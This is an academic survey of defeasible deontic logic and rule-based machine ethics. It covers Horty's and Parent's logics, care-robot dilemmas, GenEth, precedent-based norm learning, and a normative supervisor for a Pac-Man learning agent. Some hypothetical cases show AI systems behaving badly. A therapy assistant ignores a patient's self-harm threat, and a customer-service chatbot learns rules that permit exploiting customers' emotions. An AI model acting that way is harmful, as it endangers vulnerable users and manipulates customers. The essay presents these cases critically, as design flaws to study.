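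There is a case for dropping a duty once it is settled that it won't be fulfilled. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, considers a man who ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Once it is settled that he is not going, Horty's logic and Parent's own both conclude that he ought not to tell them, and neither yields a duty to go. Parent requires duties to be consistent with settled facts because people can only have a duty to do what they can do. This requirement is sensible when the man is deciding what to do next, but judging whether he did wrong also requires the original duty.

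One remedy is to use defaults whose conclusions are statements about duties. "The robot ought to keep the secret" is consistent with "the robot did not keep the secret", so the violation does not block the default. Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018), in *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, apply this approach to an example from James Forrester. John ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently, and he does kill her. Their logic yields both the violated duty and the duty to kill gently without contradiction. However, killing gently implies killing, so in their logic the duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill, which they acknowledge is unwanted. This result also puts the two duties into separate extensions, so a skeptical reasoner accepts neither.

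### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) adds duties and permissions to the defeasible logic described earlier. In the version by Governatori and colleagues, the arrow ⇒_O marks a rule that creates an obligation, and ⇒_P marks one that creates a permission. The robot's rules might include:

asked ⇒_O secret

O(secret), ¬secret ⇒_O apologize

If the woman asked for secrecy and nothing defeats her request, the robot derives O(secret). A duty does not imply that anybody fulfills it, so O(secret) and ¬secret can both hold, and together they amount to a violation. If the robot tells the neighbors, it still has the duty of secrecy and also has a duty to apologize. If a danger defeats the duty of secrecy, O(secret) is not provable and the duty to apologize does not arise. (Designers who agree with Ross that an outweighed promise still calls for amends would have to write a separate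 rule for that.)

DDL also has a compensation operator, ⊗, which lists what an agent ought to do if it fails in an earlier duty. Governatori and colleagues illustrate it with a contract:

Invoice ⇒_O PayWithin7Days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

A contract requires a customer to pay within seven days. If the facts show that she hasn't, she has to pay with 5% interest, and if she doesn't do that either, she has to pay with 10%. If a designer wrote these duties as three separate rules, a customer who paid the full amount with 10% interest would have violated two of them. Governatori and colleagues think the law should regard her as having complied with the contract. If the designer instead wrote the duties as a single rule, she would have complied with it, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time.

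This is reasonable for an invoice, because the interest compensates the seller, but less reasonable for a secret. Under the rule asked ⇒_O secret ⊗ apologize, a robot that revealed the secret and then apologized would count as compliant. Governatori and colleagues also use the operator for an Australian law against offering credit without a license, which carries a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. On their reading, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied with the rule, although the same section of the law provides for up to two years in prison. Designers should probably reserve ⊗ for cases where the later duty makes up for the earlier failure, and use separate rules elsewhere.

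An act is weakly permitted if the system cannot prove that it is prohibited. Suppose one rule bars vehicles from a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule has priority. The system can prove neither duty, so an ambulance driver in an emergency is weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. An act is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly permits it. Designers can write such a rule as a defeater, like the sign that allows a U-turn, or as a ⇒_P rule. Governatori and colleagues find that both forms block a contrary obligation in the same way, but they let only ⇒_P rules list several permissions in order of preference. Nobody can violate a permission, so the next one on the list takes effect when an obligation rules out the one before it.

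Weak permission is risky in a robot because it covers anything the designers forgot to prohibit. They could require strong, or explicit, permission for dangerous acts such as handing out medicine. But even an explicit permission may need other rules before it works as an exception. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A car's program also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and others that define what counts as unsafe. DDL includes such rules, and a program can still compute all the conclusions in linear time.

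### When three norms collide

Parent's main objection to Horty concerns a conflict that involves a third norm. In his example, a cancer patient's white blood cell count may fall to a dangerous level during chemotherapy. Three norms apply:

n₁: Data ⇒ ¬Chemo (postpone the next round)

n₂: Data ⇒ Chemo (give the next round on schedule)

n₃: Chemo ⇒ Protect (if you give it, use a drug that keeps the cell count safe)

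Data stands for the information on which the doctors base the treatment, and the ranking is n₁ < n₂ < n₃. In Horty's logic and in Parent's, the doctors ought to give both the chemotherapy and the drug as long as the drug is available. If the patient is allergic to the drug, ¬Protect is a fact. In Horty's logic, n₃ is then conflicted and drops out. Of the two remaining norms, n₂ ranks higher, so the doctors ought to give the chemotherapy without the drug.

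Parent uses input/output logic to compare the largest sets of norms whose duties are consistent with one another and with the facts. One is {n₂}, which cannot also include n₃ because n₂ and n₃ together require the drug. The other is {n₁, n₃}, since n₃ requires nothing if there is no chemotherapy. Parent prefers the second set because n₃ outranks n₂, so the doctors ought to postpone. Before comparing ranks, he discards any set whose duties are only some of those in another set. His version therefore agrees with Horty's about the heat and the window, unlike the version of input/output logic in which the heat stayed off.

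Parent thinks the disagreement arises because Horty treats reasons for action like reasons for belief. Adults usually have jobs, but learning that a student has no job is no reason to doubt that she is an adult. Reasoning backwards in this way does seem to work for duties. If giving chemotherapy would create a more important duty that the doctors cannot fulfill, they have a reason not to give it.

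Horty suggested replying to Parent by rewriting each norm as an unconditional command to make a conditional true. The third norm becomes ⊤ ⇒ (Chemo → Protect), and the doctors ought to postpone. But this method gives odd results in other cases. Suppose you ought to wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't. If your suit is at the cleaner's, the rewritten norms imply that you ought to wear a raincoat whatever the weather.

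The objection rests on a single pattern, and Parent says he can think of no other example about duties in which the two accounts differ. His own method also fails on a question of belief, since it implies that the new Microsoft employee in the well-paid department is a millionaire. Still, a care robot might well face the chemotherapy pattern, and giving the treatment without protection could kill the patient. The robot's designers may need one method for deriving its beliefs and another for deriving its duties.

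### Instructions that change over time

People will also give the robot instructions and later change their minds. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a system that handles such changes. It records what a person said and when, and uses Reiter-style defaults to infer what that person now considers obligatory, optional or impermissible.

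A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so if your sister says "Do not help me cook", you can infer that you should not help her cook vegetables. An obligation extends to more general acts, so somebody who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Later statements that contradict these inferences defeat them. Olson and colleagues prove that when two statements about the same act conflict, the later one prevails wherever both apply. If your sister says that you must help cook on Monday and then that you must not help cook in the morning, you must not help on Monday morning.

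The calculus also shows that some apparent conflicts are not real. Suppose someone says that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook in the morning is optional. Earlier systems treat these statements as conflicting and prefer the more specific one. Olson and colleagues argue that the statements do not conflict, because a duty to cook does not imply a duty to cook in any particular way.

The proofs establish which statement prevails, but not whether the speaker intended that result. Only a statement made at the same time or later can act as a defeater. Suppose the woman tells the robot on Monday that it may discuss her medication with her doctor, and on Tuesday that it must not discuss her medication with anyone. The robot will infer that it may no longer discuss her medication with the doctor. She may have meant that, or assumed that Monday's permission still held.

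### Ranking situations by how good and how normal they are

An older tradition in deontic logic ranks possible situations from best to worst instead of using defaults. "If A, then B ought to be the case", written O(B/A), is true if B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. This approach handles violations well. For example, if having no fence is best, a white fence is worse and a brown fence is worse still, the ban on fences still applies after somebody builds one.

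A deontic logic that defines obligations as what holds in the best situations has trouble with exceptions, as Horty showed with a rule of etiquette. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. The first rule means that nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall. If one of those situations included asparagus, it would also be among the best situations with asparagus, where people do eat with their fingers. So none of the best situations includes asparagus, and the logic implies that you ought not to be served any.

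Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, solves this by ranking situations twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal. How good a situation is depends on which duties it violates, but a duty does not count as violated if a more specific duty overrides it in that situation:

| Asparagus? | Fingers? | Duty violated |
|---|---|---|
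| no | no | none |
| no | yes | the general ban on eating with fingers |
| yes | yes | none, because the asparagus rule overrides the ban |
| yes | no | the asparagus rule |

Two of these situations violate nothing, and one of them includes asparagus, so there is no duty to avoid asparagus. But the same fact would cancel the general ban on eating with your fingers, since doing so can be as good as not doing so. Parent therefore adds the statement that people are not normally served asparagus and evaluates each duty only in the most normal situations that fit it. Without asparagus, eating with your fingers is worse than not doing so, so the general ban still holds.

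The definition of overriding also includes a test that separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. A duty overrides another only if its premise is more specific, the two duties conflict, and its premise is compatible with fulfilling the other duty. Someone served asparagus can still obey the ban on eating with fingers, so the asparagus rule can override that ban. The rule that a fence must be white cannot override a ban on fences, because anyone who has a fence is already violating the ban. In Hatschka and colleagues' method, by contrast, designers classify each norm themselves.

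Parent proves that a duty extends to every more specific case in which the agent can still fulfill it, provided no more specific duty overrides it. He also gives conditions under which a general duty survives being overridden. He proves that a simpler version, without the normality ranking, corresponds exactly to input/output logic. Deciding whether a duty holds in that version is therefore no harder than skeptical reasoning in default logic, though such reasoning can still be much slower than reasoning in DDL.

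Parent's semantics does not yet include permissions that act as exceptions, so it cannot express the rule that cottages by the sea may have a fence. It also lacks a priority ordering among duties. Specificity cannot settle the conflict between keeping the woman's confidence and acting on the danger to her grandson, so the semantics leaves the robot with both duties.

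## Where the rules, exceptions and priorities come from

Logic alone cannot determine whether protecting the grandson takes priority over keeping the woman's confidence, so someone has to supply that priority and the rules it applies to. Designers can write both by hand, or they can collect people's judgments about particular cases and have a program derive the rules.

### Two sets of rules written by hand

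In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021) wrote rules for two cases and ran them in Prolog, a logic programming language. They extended the defeasible logic of Antoniou and colleagues to obligations by adding one proof condition. The original logic treats only "it is not the case that she ought to go" as the opposite of "she ought to go", so the program could derive both a duty to go and a duty not to go. Under the added condition, the program can derive a duty to do something only if it can also overcome every rule for a duty not to do it. They expect this to rule out contradictory duties but leave the proof for later.

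Their first case uses rules from the Covid-19 pandemic. Everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a face mask. People who can't have the vaccine for health reasons have no duty to get it, and people with a mask exemption have no duty to wear one. Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub, but a defeater rule exempts key workers from the ban on going to work. Each exception outranks the rule it limits.

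Ms C. and Ms L. are both unvaccinated. Ms C. is a key worker and can't have the vaccine for health reasons. The program derives that both women ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub, and that Ms L. ought also to get vaccinated and stay away from work. Each exception is a separate rule, so designers can add one when the guidance changes without editing the rule it limits. Dennis and Perea del Olmo think this also makes the rules easier for the people affected to understand.

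Ms C. has to stay away from the pub even though she broke no duty by remaining unvaccinated. The rule's premise is that a person is unvaccinated, whatever the reason, which is sensible for a measure against infection. If the government had meant the ban as a penalty, the premise should also have included a duty to get vaccinated.

The second case comes from a discussion of nursing ethics. Mrs. A., who is 88 and lives alone, goes into the hospital with anemia. Her hemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months, perhaps because her stomach is bleeding, which would kill her without treatment. The doctors want to begin with an examination, but she refuses it and any further treatment. Anemia this severe can affect a patient's judgment, so it is unclear whether her refusal counts. With the variables left out and some names changed, the main rules are:

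a₁: anemia ⇒ bleeding

a₂: bleeding ⇒ fatal

a₃: fatal ⇒ O(treat)

a₄: O(treat) ⇒ O(examine)

a₅: O(treat) ⇒ O(getConsent)

a₆: anemia ⇒ ¬capable

a₇: ¬capable ⇒ O(consultFamily)

a₈: ¬capable ⇒ ¬refused

a₉: livingWill ⇒ capable

a₁₀: refused ⇝ O(¬treat)

Here "capable" means that Mrs. A. is able to make the decision. A living will is a document in which a person decides in advance about medical treatment. The rankings include a₉ > a₆, a₁₀ > a₃ and a₈ > a₁₀. Dennis and Perea del Olmo report these results:

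| Facts besides the anemia | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| none | obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her family |
| She refuses. | the same |
| She refuses and has a living will. | no recommendation |

They explain that the refusal makes no difference in the second variant because the anemia casts doubt on her capacity, but their proof conditions do not seem to support this result. The program receives the refusal as a fact, and a defeasible rule such as a₈ cannot overturn a fact. The defeater rule a₁₀ should therefore block the duty to treat, leaving only the duty to consult the family. Designers could avoid the problem by entering only the fact that Mrs. A. said no and letting the program infer by default that she validly refused. Doubts about her capacity could then defeat that inference.

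In the third variant, the living will outranks the anemia as evidence of her capacity. The program can no longer prove that she is incapable, so it derives no duty to consult her family, and nothing casts doubt on her refusal. The refusal then blocks the duty to treat her. The duties to examine her and obtain her consent disappear too, because they depend on the duty to treat.

The program cannot conclude that the doctor ought not to treat Mrs. A, because a₁₀ is a defeater rule, which can only block the duty to treat. Since the program cannot prove that treatment is prohibited, the doctor has weak permission to treat her against her living will. The designers would have to write a₁₀ as a defeasible rule to get a prohibition. Dennis and Perea del Olmo explain this difference themselves with a simpler example about whales, so even people who know the logic well can easily overlook it.

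Rule a₉ also infers from the living will that Mrs. A. can make decisions now, although the will is only evidence that she could when she signed it. This is harmless here because it only upholds her earlier refusal. But if somebody later added a rule that a capable patient may sign a contract, the program would wrongly conclude that Mrs. A. may sign one.

### What the hand-written rules leave out

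When Mrs. A. has not refused, Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program derives a duty to obtain consent and a duty to examine her. They acknowledge that the output does not indicate that consent has to come first, and that the duty to examine her does not depend on whether she consents.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo could have made consent a premise of the rule for examining her. But they would then have needed a separate rule for seeking consent, and they think the need to examine her creates the duty to seek it. A reviewer suggested adding time points to the statements. The two authors agree that this is possible, but worry that the people affected would find the rules harder to follow.

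The system also cannot reason from ends to means. Dennis and Perea del Olmo gave it a rule that a government ought to enable international travel and another that vaccine passports would do so, but it could not conclude that the government ought to introduce vaccine passports. They suggest that if X brings about Y, an agent who ought to bring about Y should also have a duty to do X. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it would give a robot that ought to warm the woman's bedroom a duty to set fire to the curtains. A better rule would have to compare different means and their side effects, and Dennis and Perea del Olmo point to research on the ethics of whole plans.

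Better logic would not solve the ethical knowledge engineering problem, because a system's conclusions are ethical only if somebody has specified the rules and priorities correctly. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes acquiring norms in a form that machines can use as a central unsolved problem. It is funding a project, co-led by Horty, that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into this form automatically.

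### Whole moral theories in answer set programming

Designers can also write a general moral theory and let a program apply it. Ganascia's programs about lying did this for one dilemma. In 2017 he, Fiona Berreby and Gauvain Bourgne published a modular framework in answer set programming that covers many more theories. According to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), these include two forms of utilitarianism, codes of conduct, Kant's principle about treating people as ends, and the doctrine of double effect. That doctrine forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

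To apply such principles, a program must determine what an action causes. Sarmiento and colleagues, who include Ganascia and Bourgne, criticize two common shortcuts. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it toward one person. Some programs list that person's death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which makes the act look much like shooting him. Others compare the situation before and after the act and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley is diverted, such a program attributes that death to the agent too. The 2017 framework is one of the few to avoid these errors, because it represents the course of events and derives causes from it.

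Designers who build an ethical theory into a system still have to make moral decisions. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) object that the framework judges an action by one principle at a time and gives no final answer when the principles disagree. Someone also has to describe each situation in enough detail. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination, which raises different moral questions if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and different ones again if most people with the allergy belong to one ethnic group. They say current systems are far from handling this complexity.

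### Priorities from ethicists' judgments

Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that a program could learn the rankings, and perhaps the defeaters, from cases on which ethicists agree. Their model is GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GENETH*. GenEth starts with no duties at all. A user describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters example cases and indicates the right action in each. In the main example, a patient doesn't take a prescribed medication, and a reminder system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The user enters four cases:

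| Case | Right action | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will harm the patient, who refuses it. | notify | a duty to minimize harm |
| The dose has a small benefit, and the patient doesn't want it. | do not notify | duties to maximize benefit and respect autonomy |
| The dose has a considerable benefit, and the patient doesn't want it. | notify | a wider scale for benefit |
| The dose has a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond. | notify | a duty to maximize interaction |

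Users make these additions when GenEth detects a contradiction. In the second case, for example, notifying is wrong even though it would benefit the patient, which harm and benefit alone cannot explain. GenEth prompts the user for another feature, and the user enters the patient's autonomy. The third case then has the same features as the second but the opposite answer. The user can either change one of the answers or find a difference between the cases, and decides that the two benefits differ in size.

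GenEth represents each duty by a number for how well an action satisfies it. Let Δbenefit be the value for one action minus the value for the other, and likewise for the other duties. The program starts with a principle that prefers every action to every other, then raises the minimum differences until the principle fits all the cases. In the end, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

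- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δinteraction ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1

A positive Δharm means the first action avoids harm better. Notifying gives a Δbenefit of 2 if the benefit is small and 4 if it is considerable. The patient's wishes therefore outweigh a small benefit but not a considerable one. A fixed ranking of the two duties could not produce both results.

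The principle fits the four cases, but it can give strange results in others. Suppose one action prevents harm and the other brings a considerable benefit. The condition on harm makes the first action preferable, and the condition on benefit makes the second preferable, so the two tie under the principle. Anderson and Anderson are right to call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional.

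They first tested GenEth by showing that it could rediscover a principle from their earlier work. They then used the case of the unresponsive patient to extend that principle.

### Learning rules with exceptions

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for rules that fit a set of examples. Dyoub and colleagues use the same technique to teach a customer-service chatbot. A trainer types in questions and answers and labels each answer as ethical or unethical. The first example is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, which the trainer labels unethical. From this one example, the program learns that every answer is unethical:

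unethical(V) ← answer(V)

Next comes an acceptable answer that has evidence behind it. The program narrows the rule to fit:

unethical(V) ← answer(V), not_SupportEvidence(V)

The program rewrites the general rule to account for the exception, so nobody has to rank the exception above the rule. A designer using defeasible logic would have kept the general rule and added the exception separately.

Learned rules can differ from what the trainer intended. Dyoub and colleagues want a chatbot to learn that it is unethical to manipulate customers by stirring up fear or sadness. But one of their examples, an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, is labelled "not unethical". At that point, the learned rules forbid making unsupported claims and spreading false beliefs but allow exploiting customers' emotions. Someone reading the rules could notice this, which would be much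 harder with a neural network.

The program can only use the conditions its designers defined, which in this example are missing evidence, false beliefs and the exploitation of emotions. So no number of examples could teach it that an answer is unethical because it reveals another customer's address. Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and had not yet tried the chatbot in real conversations.

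### Building up rules by precedent

Judges in common-law countries develop the law case by case, and each new decision must respect earlier ones. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in the same way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the result as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

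The method builds on Horty's reason model of precedent, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out formally. A case consists of an outcome, a reason and a set of factors, each of which favors one side. The reason is a set of factors on the winning side that the judge considers sufficient for the outcome, given all the factors on the other side. A decision therefore creates a rule and establishes which opposing factors that rule outweighs.

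Suppose a panel decides cases for the care robot. In the first case, the woman has asked for secrecy, the matter embarrasses her, and somebody else is in danger. The panel decides that the robot should tell the doctor because of the danger. This decision establishes that danger outweighs her request and her embarrassment together.

In the next case, somebody is in danger and the woman has asked for secrecy, but the matter is not embarrassing. The panel cannot choose silence, because its first decision implies that the danger outweighs her request.

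In a third case, somebody is in danger and the woman has asked for secrecy, but there is a new factor: the doctor is known to gossip. The panel can still decide that the robot should tell him. It can also choose silence because of the gossip, which would not contradict any earlier decision, since none compared gossip with danger. The method can therefore produce an exception to the rule about danger without anybody having to foresee the gossiping doctor when writing the rule.

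If the panel instead follows the first decision and has the robot tell the gossiping doctor, it also changes the rules. This new decision establishes that danger outweighs the gossip and the woman's request together, so the panel can no longer choose silence in a case with the same factors. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) credits Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon with discovering that merely following a precedent can change the law. Following a precedent can strengthen it, but cannot reverse the outcome of a case that earlier decisions had already settled.

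A decision can be consistent with earlier ones and still be wrong. If the panel had decided in its first case that embarrassment outweighs danger, the method would have required the robot to keep quiet in every later case with just those two factors. Courts can overrule bad precedents, and a panel for a robot would need some way to do the same.

### A therapy assistant that learns from objections

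Some of the researchers behind the simulated delivery robot at the bridge have developed a similar method for correcting an AI agent. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate moral module uses Horty's logic to work out which types of action are permissible. The agent chooses among these, and another module blocks any action that is not of a permissible type. When the agent does something wrong, a moral advisor, who might be a user or a committee of experts, objects by specifying what the agent did, what it should have done and why.

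Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It begins with two defaults:

g₁: Private(x) ⇒ Protect(x)

g₂: Wish(x) ⇒ Follow(x)

The assistant ought to protect private information (g₁) and follow the patient's explicit wishes (g₂), and g₂ has priority over g₁. A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so g₁ requires the assistant to protect it. Calling for help would reveal it, so the assistant does nothing.

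The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module has no such rule, so it adds one:

g₃: Foreseeable(x) ⇒ Report(x)

It also ranks g₃ above every default that the patient's message triggered. The message triggered only g₁, so the new ranking is g₁ < g₃. If the same message arrives again, the assistant ought to report the risk.

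Another message adds a request not to intervene, which triggers all three defaults. The duty to report outranks the duty to protect the location but has no ranking relative to the duty to follow the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect the request.

Jahn and colleagues leave this choice to the agent. The agent might estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would succeed, but also which option better serves its therapeutic goals. They designed the system to separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals, but here the part that pursues goals decides the most serious moral question.

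The result is also odd because the duty to protect the patient's location stays defeated even if the assistant respects the request, reports nothing and so has no reason to reveal where he is. Under Horty's original definition, g₃ defeats g₁ as long as g₃ is triggered, even when the assistant does not act on it. The assistant could keep the plan from the emergency services and still be free to tell somebody else that the patient is in the park.

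The way the module learns priorities also makes them depend on incidental details of a case. Suppose the patient in the first case had also asked the assistant to call him by his first name. That request would have triggered g₂, so the module would have ranked g₃ above g₂ as well. Because of that request, the assistant would then have had to report the risk in the second case. Horty's reason model avoids this mistake because it compares the reason for a decision only with factors that favored the other side.

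### What the prototypes tested

Baum and colleagues' 2024 version uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent starts without any moral rules. If it waits at the bridge while somebody drowns, a "moral judge" tells it that it should have rescued the person, and the agent adds the corresponding default rule or gives it higher priority. Baum and colleagues developed this method in theory and ran no experiments.

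A year later, one of them, Dargasz, built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. Her paper, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), reports that the agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. She also compared it with an agent that learns ethical behavior through its rewards, and found limitations in her own design.

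The moral judge in these experiments was a program whose rules Dargasz had written in advance. The experiments therefore tested whether the agent can learn rules that somebody already knows. They could not show whether it would learn good rules from the objections of people, who forget things and disagree with each other.

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that their approach is feasible. They have not yet measured how much the moral module slows an agent down or reduces its performance, how reliably the agent follows the rules in unfamiliar situations, or how well the system can use advice from real people.

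### Who decides, and how mistakes come to light

Designers who write the rules by hand have authority over them, whether or not they have any special knowledge of ethics. Anderson and Anderson want principles to come from a consensus of ethicists, while Jahn and colleagues leave open who the advisor should be. The choice of advisor could greatly affect what the care robot does, because the woman, her daughter and her doctor might each object to different things. Dennis and Perea del Olmo think that users or groups of stakeholders may also need a principled way to change the rules once a system is in use.

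When a system learns its norms from whatever people happen to do, nobody clearly controls which norms it learns. Olson cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive views from people on Twitter, and argues that norms learned only from examples depend entirely on those examples. GenEth and the precedent method reduce this risk by having selected people decide each case. But somebody still has to select those people, and their decisions can be expressed only in terms of the factors or conditions that the designers listed.

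These methods also differ in how they handle disagreement. GenEth makes the user resolve a contradiction before it continues, and the precedent method rules out any decision that conflicts with earlier ones. Baum and colleagues' learning procedure has no such check. If one advisor objects that the robot should have rescued somebody instead of waiting, and another later objects that it should have waited instead of rescuing somebody, the procedure ranks each default above the other. Baum and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent feedback to future research. Two designers writing rules by hand can create the same kind of cycle, but a program can check the whole ranking for cycles before anybody uses it.

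Other mistakes are harder to catch, because the rules can be consistent and still wrong. Nothing in the program for Mrs. A. shows that a duty not to treat her is missing, so somebody who expects that duty has to run the case and notice that it isn't there. Jahn and colleagues' system makes it easier to find what went wrong after an objection, because the moral module can compare the agent's action with the list of permissible ones. If the action was on the list, the rules are at fault. If it wasn't, the agent chose badly and the module that should have blocked the action also failed.

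However, an advisor can only object to something the agent has already done. In the therapy example, the assistant learns to report the danger only after a patient says he is going to the park to hurt himself and it does nothing. Its designers would need to collect such objections in simulations before letting it talk to patients.

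## Making a robot or learning agent obey defeasible rules

Default rules only yield conclusions. For a robot to obey them, its designers have to supply facts from its sensors and turn the conclusions into limits on what its motors do. Most systems do this in a loop. A program translates sensor readings into facts, a reasoner derives obligations and prohibitions, these remove or re-rank the available actions, and the robot carries out one of those left.

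### One decision, step by step

*Autonomous Decision-Making with Incomplete Information and Safety Rules based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Vilchis-Medina, Lesire-Cabaniols and Godary-Dejean, 2023) uses Reiter's default logic to control a 30-kilogram underwater robot. Its normal mission is to survey the seabed along a straight line and return to the ship.

Suppose the robot is about to begin its survey, but has received neither a GPS signal nor a signal from its acoustic positioning system. The program records both failures as facts. By default, the robot assumes that it knows where it is:

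( : Localized) / Localized

A strict rule derives ¬Localized when both signals are missing, so this default does not apply. The reasoner also checks for emergencies, and the robot shuts down immediately if its battery is low or it has hit something. Otherwise the reasoner selects a goal. The default goal is to complete the survey, but ¬Localized defeats it, so the robot needs another goal. A separate planning program then works out the actions that would achieve that goal.

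The first planned action then goes back to the reasoner for a second check. Another default allows the robot to do whatever the planner proposes next:

(Next(a) : Safe(a)) / Safe(a)

One exception is that a survey is not safe when the robot's position is unknown. This exception would block a survey even if the planner proposed one.

Each step can go wrong. A GPS reading may be off by fifty meters, and unless something indicates low precision, the robot will keep treating its position as known. The designers may have forgotten a rule, for example about fishing nets. The robot may also reach the right conclusion but translate it into the wrong action. When the robot is lost, the formal rules of Vilchis-Medina and colleagues merely prohibit the survey, but their program listing shuts the robot down. A robot that only stops the survey could surface and look for a GPS signal, which a robot that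 has shut down may be unable to do. Finally, the action may not have the planned effect, because a current can carry the robot off its line.

The full theory has 44 rules, made up of 17 normal defaults and 27 exceptions, and some come from a risk analysis. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues ran two simulations, one in which the robot loses its position and one in which it has to shut down. They report that computing time grew almost linearly, far more slowly than in the worst case for default logic, although 44 rules are too few to show whether this would hold for a much larger theory.

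### A supervisor for a learning agent

The underwater robot's planner works with explicit goals and actions, so its designers could connect it to a reasoner fairly easily. An agent that has learned by trial and error has only a policy, which selects an action for each situation and contains no rules to edit. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by putting a separate program, called a normative supervisor, between the part of the agent that observes and the part that chooses.

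They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. Eating one of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The experiments added a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s and picks the action with the highest estimate.

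Suppose that Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is in the next cell to the north. The supervisor turns the positions and the ghost's state into facts and uses three rules, here with simplified names:

v₁: ⇒_O ¬eat

v₂: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) → northRange

v₃: scared, northRange, O(¬eat) ⇒_O ¬North

The first rule bans eating ghosts. The agent can only move north, south, east or west or stand still, so the other two rules specify when moving north counts as eating a ghost. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives O(¬North), and the supervisor deletes North from the list of possible actions. A similar rule excludes standing still, because the ghost might move into Pac-Man's cell. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

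*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer series of tests, with 1,000 games for each set of rules. Without the supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.74 of them per game and won 90.9% of its games. With the supervisor, it ate 0.043 per game and won 90.7%. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because it earned almost no points for ghosts. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions.

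Some violations happened because a fact changed after the supervisor checked it. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it. No rule prohibited the move when the supervisor approved it, because the ghost was not yet scared. The researchers added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from certain dangerous places when a ghost was near. The violations stopped in a test of 100 games in which only blue ghosts were off limits. But in the later test of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra rule, so the experiments do not show that the rule helped.

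Stricter rules greatly reduced the agent's wins. When the supervisor barred Pac-Man from the cells with power pellets, the agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. It does not need power pellets to win, but it had learned its policy without the supervisor, so it often preferred a move that the supervisor now barred. Its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost caught it. When the supervisor barred whole regions that also contained food pellets, the agent lost every game.

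### When every action breaks a rule

In a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, every move may lead to eating one. The filter would then leave the agent nothing to do, so the supervisor looks for the least bad action. For each action a, it adds O(a) to the theory as a fact and counts how many rules apply and how many are defeated:

score(a) = applied − defeated.

The agent takes the action with the highest score and uses its learned policy to break ties. In the 2022 tests, this calculation took 45.6 milliseconds on average.

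The score can also account for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then returned to a situation from an earlier game in which every action broke the vegan rule. Moving east or west now also broke the new rule, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

Counting broken rules is a crude way to measure how bad an action is. Unless a priority has already decided the case, breaking two trivial rules counts as worse than breaking one important rule. The count also depends on how the designers wrote the rules. If a designer splits one prohibition into two rules, violating it counts twice, even though the act is the same.

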